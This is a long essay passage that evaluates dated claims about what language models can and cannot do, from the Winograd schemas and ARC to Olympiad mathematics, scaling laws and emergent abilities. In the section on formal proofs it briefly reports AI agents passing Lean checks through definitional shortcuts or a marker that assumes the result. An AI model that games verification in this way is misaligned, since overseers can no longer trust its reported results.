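In current debates, people who deny that language models have mental states seldom start by assuming that the models behave perfectly. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two kinds of argument that they use more often.

Grzankowski and colleagues call one form of argument the robustness strategy. If a model solves a problem and then fails a trivially altered version, a critic can say that it never had the ability. Similarly, a tutor who thought a student had learned arithmetic would suspect memorised answers if the student did no better than chance on other teachers' tests. They accept this form of argument but think people apply it too quickly.

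Models sometimes fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. They used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they may have received the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters, which would make the error more a problem of perception than of counting. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash, and one user concluded that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation". People make the same kind of error. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" although they know it was Noah, and nobody infers from this that they cannot reason.

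This is persuasive about single slips, but less so when a model fails across a whole class of problems it ought to be able to solve, as GPT-4 did with the rarer ciphers. If someone can always find a cause for a failure that leaves the ability intact, their belief in the ability is as untestable as the critic's disbelief. Grzankowski and colleagues recognise that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability, but they don't say how catastrophic it must be.

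They call the other approach the etiological strategy, because it relies on how a model came about or how it works. In one form, the critic says that the model's training already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to attribute a mental state to it. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists give to young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has understood that Sally holds a false belief. When a model gives the same answer, the critic says that it only predicted the next token.

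For that to work, the critic's explanation has to compete with the one in terms of mental states and be the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that it usually competes. A neural explanation of why someone went to the kitchen does not normally make it false that she went because she was hungry. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, so a model that is predicting the next token may also be adding. They concede an important exception for consciousness. A model trained on countless descriptions of people's feelings would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so its training does compete with consciousness as an explanation of what it writes.

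The critic's explanation is simpler. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that next-token prediction can be offered as an explanation of any output, and compare this to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion. They say such accounts "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing". By contrast, if a model passed the Sally-Anne test because it can work out what people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability, and researchers can check whether it does.

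They anticipate the objection that token prediction implies the model will do worse when the wording changes. They reply that this expectation comes from a different hypothesis, that the model is matching superficial patterns. A token predictor might do that, or it might have a general grasp of what people believe. Their reply seems right about the slogan alone, but it is too sweeping if it covers every explanation from training, since McCoy and colleagues derived predictions from the training goal by adding premises to it.

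The etiological strategy also has a stricter form, and Grzankowski and colleagues take the 2021 passage as their example. Here the critic claims that a system can understand language only if it has a history of dealing with other speakers and having to work out what they wanted, and that a language model has no such history, so understanding can't explain its fluency. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may well learn to represent people's intentions while predicting what people write, or while learning to please human raters, and that cognitive science is too young for anyone to be confident about which histories understanding requires.

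They put the burden of proof on the critic, who is trying to rule something out. That is a fair reply to the word "can't" in the 2021 paper, but it gives no reason to believe that a given model represents its reader's thoughts, which has to be tested with experiments on that model.

### What the phrase is for

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats "stochastic parrot" as a warning against inferring understanding from fluent language alone. That warning has a good record. When Bender and her co-authors were writing in late 2020, language models mostly worked in the background, for example by helping transcription software choose between similar-sounding sentences. Bender recalls in *Unsafe AI for Education* that they felt "on thin ice" writing about machines that publish text of their own, but they still warned that people would take such text for the words of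 someone who stood behind it.

That warning does well on the four checks. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" published it in March 2021 and derived it from how people interpret language. It was not very precise, but Blake Lemoine's belief fifteen months later that LaMDA was sentient was a clear example of what it described. The reasoning behind the warning is about readers and applies to any machine that writes well, so the warning's success is not evidence about what happens inside such a machine.

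The worry also grows as the systems improve. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. Clumsy Hebrew might have made the police suspect a mistranslation, but the fluent text gave them no hint of the error. Bender and colleagues expected longer passages of fluent text to hide such errors even better.

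"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raises the concern that nobody is accountable for synthetic text. A footnote suggests that one clear way to recognise communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that standard, a model could have communicative intent at an airline that honours whatever its chatbot promises and lack it, with identical parameters, at a firm that disclaims everything. This is a serious point about institutions, but it also shows how far the paper's idea of intent is from any measure of ability.

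Bender returns to the same problem in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), which advises people to describe systems by their function and to treat the people who use them as the agents. A journalist following this advice would write that an insurer used a program to reject a claim, not that the AI rejected it, so the customer would know whom to complain to.

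*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* suggests the metaphor may work against this aim, because people who picture a language model as a parrot may see little need to regulate it. There seems to be no direct evidence either way. Salvaggio reports a more ordinary problem in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*. He defended the phrase to a room of AI developers in San Francisco and found that many people stop listening as soon as they hear it. He thinks critics should not base their arguments on the systems being useless, since the objections about labour, waste and accountability apply to useful systems too.

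Bender asked Salvaggio whether he meant that models can do something that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) denies, and if so, what. He answered that they generate text, code or images on request, and that this sometimes gives people what they asked for. He reads the paper as a description of what we can safely infer from a model's output, not as an indictment of what the system can do.

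### From "does not understand" to "cannot do"

Bender herself doesn't always keep to that reading. According to The Student Life, she told students in a November 2024 lecture that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that they might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, a toy that answers every question with one of twenty stock phrases.

"By chance" could mean that the model gives correct answers without aiming at the truth. That is a claim about understanding or purpose, and a perfect score would not refute it. But a Magic 8 ball is also useless as a source of answers, and the comparison is only good advice for students if models are similarly unreliable. If "by chance" means that, it is wrong. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 90 or more is less than 1 in 10⁴². Nor is luck a serious explanation for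 the best model solving all 80 programming problems in Python in the study of obscure languages.

The same shift occurs in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, which reports Bender's view that these systems do not reason or create, but only combine information based on probability. Whether this limits what they can produce depends on what "create" means.

A clearer case comes from the October 2024 interview. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had told Stanford students that they could tell a language model to clone TikTok, take all its users and music, and write the program in thirty seconds. Bender said that this showed complete ignorance of how language models work: "No, you can't instruct it to do that for you." Her remark has a date, and she presents it as a consequence of how the models work, but it is less clear what she was ruling out, because Schmidt's request has several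 parts. Two years later, models write working software from a description, and they can easily produce a simple video-sharing app. No model can bring over TikTok's users, though, and Bender rightly added that a social network's value lies in its people.

"It does not understand" implies "it can't write the app" only if writing the app requires understanding. Searle and Block would not have granted this for any task that consists of producing the right symbols. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) leaves the question open, since it allows that models succeed wherever manipulating form is enough, and code is form. To predict a failure, a critic has to find a reason in the task. Schmidt's plan had such a reason to fail, though it was unrelated to meaning. TikTok's users have their accounts with TikTok, and a new program gives them no reason to leave.

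## Other dated claims about what language models could not do

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought he had found a task that statistical programs would fail because it relied on how people interpret pronouns.

### Pronouns and common sense

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test of such pairs as a replacement for the Turing test. They named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

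A program sees one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. The two versions differ only in the changed word, so a rule such as "choose the first noun" is right half the time. Levesque and colleagues thought the changed word would not reveal the answer either, because words such as "given" and "received" appear in similar contexts. In Winograd's example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Levesque and colleagues found it "wildly implausible" that statistics about these words could reverse the answer. People can tell who is meant because they know things about councillors and demonstrators that the sentence leaves out.

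They believed that a program would need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, but they acknowledged that they might be wrong. If statistics over large collections of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

For some years they seemed to be right. The test's website, also called *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gives the best score in a 2016 contest as 58%, not much better than chance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2018 programs that used BERT did no better on one version of the test than always giving the most common answer. It also reports that a pretrained model scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions in May 2019, and that another had scored 90.1% by November.

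Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus helped write this history, and they admit that the outcome went against their "expectations and predictions". They conclude that they were wrong to think that working out what a pronoun refers to requires common sense, and they see little evidence that the successful programs can reason with common sense consistently. In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern had written that anything that passed the test would very probably be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

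As with Bender and Koller's translation example, Kocijan and colleagues had to give up either the belief that the task needs common sense or the belief that statistical methods have none. They gave up the first, and had some independent grounds for doing so: developers had trained the programs further on similar pronoun questions, and a program that has learned to answer such questions using the fact that small things fit into large ones may be unable to use that fact for anything else. But Kocijan and colleagues made the choice after they knew the result.

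In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for solving the pronoun problem without solving the problem of understanding. That April, the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues say that these sceptics were right. They were right that programs would pass the test, but the programs that did so relied on general models of text, which nobody had designed for pronouns, so "clever tricks" describes only part of what happened.

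Levesque's argument works well against a program that counts which words occur together. He and his colleagues thought it applied to statistical methods in general, but a network that computes its probabilities turned out not to have the same limit.

### Grape juice, a table saw and GPT-4

In August 2020, three months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, Marcus and Davis (2020) reported in *GPT-3, Bloviator* how GPT-3 continued some everyday situations that a colleague had given it. In one, a thirsty person with a cold added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In two other continuations, a person cut a door in half with a table saw to get a wide table through the doorway, and a lawyer with stained trousers went to court in a bathing suit.

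Marcus and Davis attributed these errors to how GPT-3 learns. They wrote that it picks up "correlations between words, and nothing more", and that it continued the story with the drinker's death because phrases about death often follow phrases like those in the prompt. Marcus had found the same kinds of errors in GPT-2. He and Davis expected more data to make such models more fluent but not trustworthy. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied that the errors were linguistic and that more data would change them.

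Later models stopped making the individual errors. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and found that GPT-3 got between five and seven right. He bet that larger models would fix the rest. Marcus replied, in a passage Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone. In March 2023, *GPT-4 Solves Gary Marcus-Induced Flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved all 15 problems it was given.

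Some people suspected that OpenAI had patched the answers. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how a question that had produced a string of absurd replies now produced the same sensible sentence every time. Marcus has said that nobody should test a model on well-known examples word for word. One reader of the GPT-4 post altered a couple of the problems and found that the model did just as well, which is reassuring but is a very small test. Another reader pointed out that the web pages discussing these examples contain GPT-3's bad answers, not corrected ones, so a program that stitched together pieces of those pages should have repeated the mistakes. If GPT-4 learned the right answers from those pages, it was doing something more sophisticated than Marcus and Davis had described.

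Marcus had already switched to safer predictions. On Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4 came out, he published seven of them in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (Marcus, 2022). He based them on his belief that GPT-4 had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3 and therefore would not be able to build internal models of how the world works.

| What Marcus predicted | How it fared for GPT-4 |
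|---|---|
| It will make stupid errors that are hard to foresee | Held |
| It will solve many old test items but be unreliable at reasoning, especially in long or complex scenarios | Held |
| It will often hallucinate | Held |
| Nobody will be able to connect its output reliably to other programs | Partly failed, because developers soon connected it to many |
| It will not be a general intelligence, and without aids it will not drive a car reliably or beat Meta's program at the game Diplomacy | Held |
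| Aligning such systems with human values will remain unsolved | Held |
| The field will move to more structured systems, with language models as one part | He allowed a decade |

Marcus's record is good, but it is weak evidence for his explanation. Someone who thought GPT-4 had a rough but useful model of the world would also have expected it to make stupid errors. If such errors had a probability of 0.99 under Marcus's view and 0.95 under the rival view, seeing them should raise an undecided observer's confidence in Marcus's view from 50% to 51%.

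Marcus said in advance that GPT-4 would solve many of the old test items and that this would not change his mind, so he did not invent his later reply under pressure. But if solving the items is no evidence that a model understands the world, GPT-3's failure to solve them was not much evidence that it lacked such understanding.

After GPT-4's release, Marcus complained that OpenAI's secrecy about the training data left people with "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". He knew that GPT-4 predicted the next token, but by his own account this was not enough to tell which problems it could handle.

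In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that his GPT-4 predictions had largely held for every model of 2024, with the seventh still pending. He republished the list for GPT-5 as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, explaining that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. Predictions that still hold after such a replacement may describe a lasting weakness, or they may be easy to fulfil. Some of Marcus's predictions have since become dated. Hallucination rates now differ greatly between models, and the programming agents of 2026 depend on connecting a model's output to other software.

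The post *gpt-4 prediction*, by another forecaster, argued that GPT-4 would not be very useful. It was more definite about what would refute the forecast, giving examples such as businesses using GPT-4 to write publishable novels or to do all the tasks of a junior software developer. GPT-4 did neither, but the forecast was about that model alone and gives no reason to expect the same of later ones.

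### A table, a bridge and a stubborn man

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models would never learn, for example, that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" that learned only from text could not know it.

LeCun's reason concerns the data, not word prediction. Earlier in the interview, *Yann LeCun* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised the common complaint that filling in missing words is "just statistics". LeCun replied that intelligence may itself be just statistics of a particular kind, and called learning by filling in gaps "our best shot at the moment". So one of the best-known claims about the limits of language models came from someone who rejected the deflationary argument.

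The claim soon failed, as GPT-3.5 had correctly answered what happens to the object by the time GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. GPT-3.5 had learned from text and from people's judgements of its answers. Writers seldom state the rule about tables, but they describe coffee spilling when somebody bumps a desk, and a learner can infer the rule from such descriptions.

LeCun's later claims are harder to test by typing a question, and a correct answer about the table does not refute them. In another Fridman interview, in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*), his examples were grabbing an object, clearing a dinner table and filling a dishwasher. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that training on text alone will "never" produce human-level intelligence. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, and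 that a person would need 400,000 years to read the text used to train a model.

In The Economist in June 2022, Hofstadter described nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and its answer was October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because he thought it didn't know that it had no idea what it was saying. In his view, it had absorbed an enormous amount of text but had no concepts.

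Within days, a reply on the forum LessWrong showed that GPT-3 could recognise such questions as nonsense if the prompt warned that some might be. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and in text a quiz question is usually followed by a confident answer. Its answer was therefore a predictable effect of its training, but did not show that it could not recognise nonsense.

Hofstadter was describing GPT-3 and did not say its successors would do no better. In a podcast interview the following summer, he said he had expected machines to stay far behind human intelligence for a very long time, and that it was traumatic to feel his core beliefs collapse. He admitted his surprise instead of saying that the newer models had only absorbed more text.

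The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull made a more technical claim in The New York Times in March 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John is so stubborn that he won't talk to anyone, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. They reasoned that a program that works by analogy might take "to talk to" to mean "to talk to someone or other", just as "John ate" means that John ate something or other.

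Few critics explain a predicted error so carefully. But readers soon reported that ChatGPT interpreted the sentence correctly. Chomsky and his co-authors hedged their prediction with "may well", so a correct reading does not refute it outright, but it does count against the view that the program relies on that analogy. A program trained to predict the next word need not rely on it, because a better account of the grammar improves the program's predictions, and training rewards that improvement.

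The same article makes the bolder claim that these programs learn languages humans could not learn as easily as ones they can. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, including some with shuffled words. The models found the altered versions harder to learn. GPT-2 is a small, old model, but Chomsky and his co-authors meant their claim to cover the whole approach.

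### Puzzles for new situations

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills efficiently and that high scores on familiar tasks do not measure it. He designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC.

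He later argued that language models did badly because they store many small procedures and reapply whichever one fits, so they have nothing to apply when a puzzle needs a procedure they have never seen. The scores were consistent with this view for five years. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were different. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI can do. He suggested that o3 had overcome the old limit by searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that fits the puzzle.

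That is an honest response to a failed expectation. Both o3 and GPT-4o write one token after another, so next-word prediction in that sense cannot have been what limited GPT-4o.

In the same announcement, Chollet made a new forecast that o3 might score under 30% on the test's upcoming second version, even with heavy computation. That version came out in March 2025, and the released o3 scored about 3% on it. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77.1%. The next month, Chollet's foundation released a third version, in which the solver has to work out the rules of small games by playing them. The leading models of the time scored under 1% on it.

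Chollet said in December 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. His new tests don't move the target, because this standard can be met and each test gives the models a fair chance to meet it.

### Proofs nobody has to trust

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, responded in Scientific American with *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She pointed out that developers can have a model produce many solutions and submit only the best, which human contestants cannot do. Every model she had asked about her field made the same subtle mistake. She wrote that she would never trust a language model, "which at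 its core is just predicting what text will come next", to give her a proof that she couldn't verify herself.

Riehl's claim was about what she should believe when a model says it has a proof, not about whether it could find one. The mechanism is a good reason for caution here, since training on likely text does not guarantee a valid argument. Her remedy was a proof assistant, such as Lean, in which the author writes the proof as computer code and a program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that this checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it. The program does not use AI, and how the author arrived at the proof makes no difference to the check. If a model wrote its proof this way, Riehl would only have to understand the statement of the theorem. In August 2025 she thought that AI was not quite able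 to do this yet.

In the spring of 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Nature (2026) reported that ChatGPT's strategy surprised specialists. On 20 May, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced that a model had refuted a much more important Erdős conjecture, from 1946, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which settled a famous prize problem. In October it released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems.

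Some observers have recorded their surprise. A reporter for Quanta Magazine (2026) wrote that when he began work on a feature in the autumn of 2025, he expected AI's effect on mathematics to be limited, because he knew that models hallucinate and had found them unreliable himself. His admission is useful evidence because hindsight bias usually makes people understate how surprised they were. Others have described a new limit. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued in August that AI had so far recombined known ideas and had not built a substantial new theory. The paper did not derive this limit from next-word prediction, and its guess was that machines would build such a theory "sooner rather than later".

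The strongest attack came in November, in *The Industrialization of Noise* by the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026). In 1979 they had argued with Alan Perlis that a proof becomes accepted through a social process in which people read it, criticise it and reuse its ideas. They now apply that argument to OpenAI's manuscripts and raise three objections, two of which concern trust.

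One is that a computer can check a proof of the wrong statement. If a model translates a conjecture into code slightly wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof of something trivial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a 2026 experiment in which 34 of 71 tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition, and another in which 19 of 44 supposed proofs relied on a marker that makes Lean assume the result. A person therefore has to check what the theorem states and what the proof assumes, though that is much less work than checking the proof. DeMillo and Lipton's own example of a faulty definition comes from human mathematicians. Under Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and mathematicians took about a century to define the solids it covers.

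They also ask whether proof checkers are themselves reliable. They report that in the summer of 2026, AI agents found bugs in Lean that let it approve a false disproof of a well-known conjecture, and that a second checker also missed the error. This is a good reason to repair the software and use several independent checkers, but not to distrust a proof because a language model wrote it, since the same bugs could let through a person's mistakes.

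Riehl's objection still applies to manuscripts that no computer has checked. Lean had verified only 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%), and OpenAI withdrew and revised several after releasing them.

DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is about value. Even if the statement is right and the software has no bugs, they ask, "So what?" Mathematicians learn only that the theorem is true from a proof nobody can read, whereas a good proof gives them ideas to use elsewhere. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues similarly that theorems are only the residue of mathematical work and that its product is human understanding. By contrast, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), thinks that those who value mathematical truth for its own sake should welcome machines that can generate and confirm it.

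This dispute is older than language models. As *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts, mathematicians argued for years about whether the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem was a proof, because a computer had checked more cases than a person could survey. No new theorem can settle the dispute, and the objection, like Searle's argument, applies even if the machine performs perfectly.

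The evidence on whether AI proofs are unreadable is mixed. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that the first mathematicians to write about the September proof needed machines to decipher it. But the refutation of the 1946 conjecture used ideas from algebraic number theory, a well-developed subject that specialists can read.

DeMillo and Lipton also claim that computer checks of "truly interesting theorems" will never give a clean result, because mathematicians keep refining their definitions: "Formal provers will always report *FAILED*". The September proof had already passed such a check. They can keep the claim only by denying that the theorem was truly interesting, which would be strange for a prize problem.

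### How the claims fared

The table leaves out Riehl's essay and the argument about value, since neither predicts what a model can do.

| Claim | Does it follow from next-word prediction? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012: statistics alone will not resolve the pronouns | No, only from counting words | Failed by 2019 |
| Chollet, 2019: existing methods cannot approach ARC | No, it concerns learning from few examples | Held for the language models of the next five years, until o3 |
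| Marcus and Davis, 2020: more data will not make such models trustworthy | Partly, since training does not reward truth | The examples fell, but models still make things up |
| LeCun, 2022: text cannot teach that objects move with a table | No, it concerns what text contains | Failed by 2023 |
| Hofstadter, 2022: GPT-3 does not know that it is talking nonsense | No | Doubtful even for GPT-3, which could spot nonsense after a warning |
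| Marcus, 2022: GPT-4 will err, hallucinate and fall short of general intelligence | Hallucination does, the rest only loosely | Mostly held |
| Chomsky and co-authors, 2023: a chatbot may well misread "too stubborn to talk to" | No, it assumes a shallow analogy | Failed almost at once |
| Chollet, 2024: o3 may score under 30% on the second ARC | No, he relied on early trials | Held |
| DeMillo and Lipton, 2026: formal checks of interesting theorems always fail | No, it concerns definitions | Already false |

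Each claim that failed depended on a premise beyond next-word prediction, about what text contains, how a network generalises or what a task requires, and that premise was wrong. Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic failed in the same way. The two forecasts about a single unreleased model or an upcoming test did better than the claims about whole classes of models, perhaps because they were less ambitious.

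This table can't provide a fair failure rate, because memorable failures are more likely to be in it. People still repeat LeCun's remark about an object on a table because it was so clearly wrong, but they soon forget a correct forecast that a model will keep making mistakes. The table also omits enthusiasts' failed forecasts. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025, while Marcus predicted with high confidence that general intelligence would not arrive in 2025. Marcus was right, but few people repeat the exchange. A fair count would have to include every claim made in some period, regardless of how it turned out.

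None of the critics in the table called something impossible and then, once a machine had done it, said they had expected it. That would have been a clear case of the AI effect. Hofstadter said he was shaken, Chollet announced a breakthrough, and Kocijan and colleagues wrote that their predictions had failed. Kocijan and colleagues came closest, since they went on to argue that the success showed little about common sense, but they did not claim to have expected it.

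The clearest case of one description being used to explain both a success and a failure comes from a single paragraph. *Imitating Imitation* (2020) quotes Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who wrote that year that GPT-3 "works in terms of statistical patterns". They gave this as the reason it correctly solved x + 4 = 10 and also as the reason it answered 50000 when they asked it to solve x + 40000 = 100000. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, although only 2 of the 2,000 problems appeared with an answer in its training data. It got about 10% of five-digit sums right. "Statistical patterns" does not explain why GPT-3's ability gave out between three digits and five, and nobody could have used the phrase to predict that boundary.

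## The same test for descriptions that credit models with understanding

"It understands arithmetic" explains GPT-3's record with sums no better than "statistical patterns" does. Anyone who understands how to add three-digit numbers can add five-digit ones with a little care, so people who credit GPT-3 with understanding should have expected it to do well at both. But it got most of the five-digit sums wrong. They can say that it understood arithmetic up to a point, but only the test results show where that point is. The same four checks therefore apply to claims of understanding: a dated record, a definite outcome, a derivation, and an honest response to failure.

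### Does good prediction require understanding?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The same month, he gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective announces on the last page who committed the crime. The next word is a name, and Sutskever argued that a model must have followed the plot to predict it well. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the television programme 60 Minutes in October 2023 that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word.

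Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. What people write depends on facts about the world, such as who had a motive or what seven plus five makes.
2. A system that does not keep track of those facts will predict some texts badly.
3. Training reduces prediction error, so it favours networks that keep track of them.
4. A model whose error is low enough therefore understands what the text is about.

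The first three steps are a good reason to expect something more than word counting, but the phrase "low enough" is a problem. Suppose the novel has 120,000 tokens and eight suspects. A model that can't identify the murderer gives each name a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of ln 8, or about 2.1. A model that has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.1. Averaged over the whole novel, the difference is less than 0.00002 per token. A model could therefore come very close to the lowest possible average penalty without solving any murders.

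Sutskever's argument does rule out a system that predicts every kind of text almost perfectly but keeps track of nothing. Block's machine with its stored conversations is a logically possible exception, but nobody could build it. However, no existing model predicts that well, so a defender can answer any failure by saying that the model does not yet predict well enough. It also matters which reality the text reflects. Web pages reflect their writers' beliefs, including mistaken ones, which is why the larger models in TruthfulQA repeated more misconceptions.

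Hinton's favourite evidence was a puzzle adapted from one Hector Levesque suggested. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that only the blue rooms needed repainting. This is decent evidence of ability, since the puzzle was unusual, but Hinton does not seem to have said beforehand what a wrong answer would show.

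### What scaling laws forecast

Scaling laws might seem to supply the missing number, because they forecast how low a model's prediction error will be before anyone trains it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that, with enough data, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average penalty by about 16%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that also covers the amount of data:

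L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average penalty per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term estimates how unpredictable text would remain for a perfect model. The others are the cost of having too few parameters and too little data. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training, for which the formula gives 1.99. For a model with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.94. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it did beat the larger Gopher. (Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in the fitted constants, but kept the form of the equation.)

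This claim is more definite than most on either side of the argument about understanding. But it comes from a curve fitted to earlier models, not from the premise that models understand. Bender could accept it as readily as Hinton, and if both expect a penalty of 1.94, a measurement of 1.94 doesn't favor either view.

The formula also gives only an average over all tokens. On a test with questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored about 68% and Gopher 60%, but the equation can't be used to convert a difference of 0.05 in the penalty into eight points on the test. People are not good at estimating such scores by judgement either. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The median forecast was 12.7%, and the actual best score was 50.3%.

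OpenAI came closer with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Both forecasts were accurate, but OpenAI published them along with the results, so outsiders have no earlier record to check. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

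### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this combination in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit sums right, the version with 13 billion got about 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The average penalty, meanwhile, fell smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, meaning that small models lack them and large ones have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results.

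Some readers took the jumps as the moment at which understanding arrived. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo offered a duller explanation. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the score is the tenth power of the accuracy per token:

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answer right |
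|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

A model that improves steadily on single tokens will seem to acquire the ability all at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one that required an exact answer and one that gave credit only for choosing the right option. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose gradually with model size instead of jumping.

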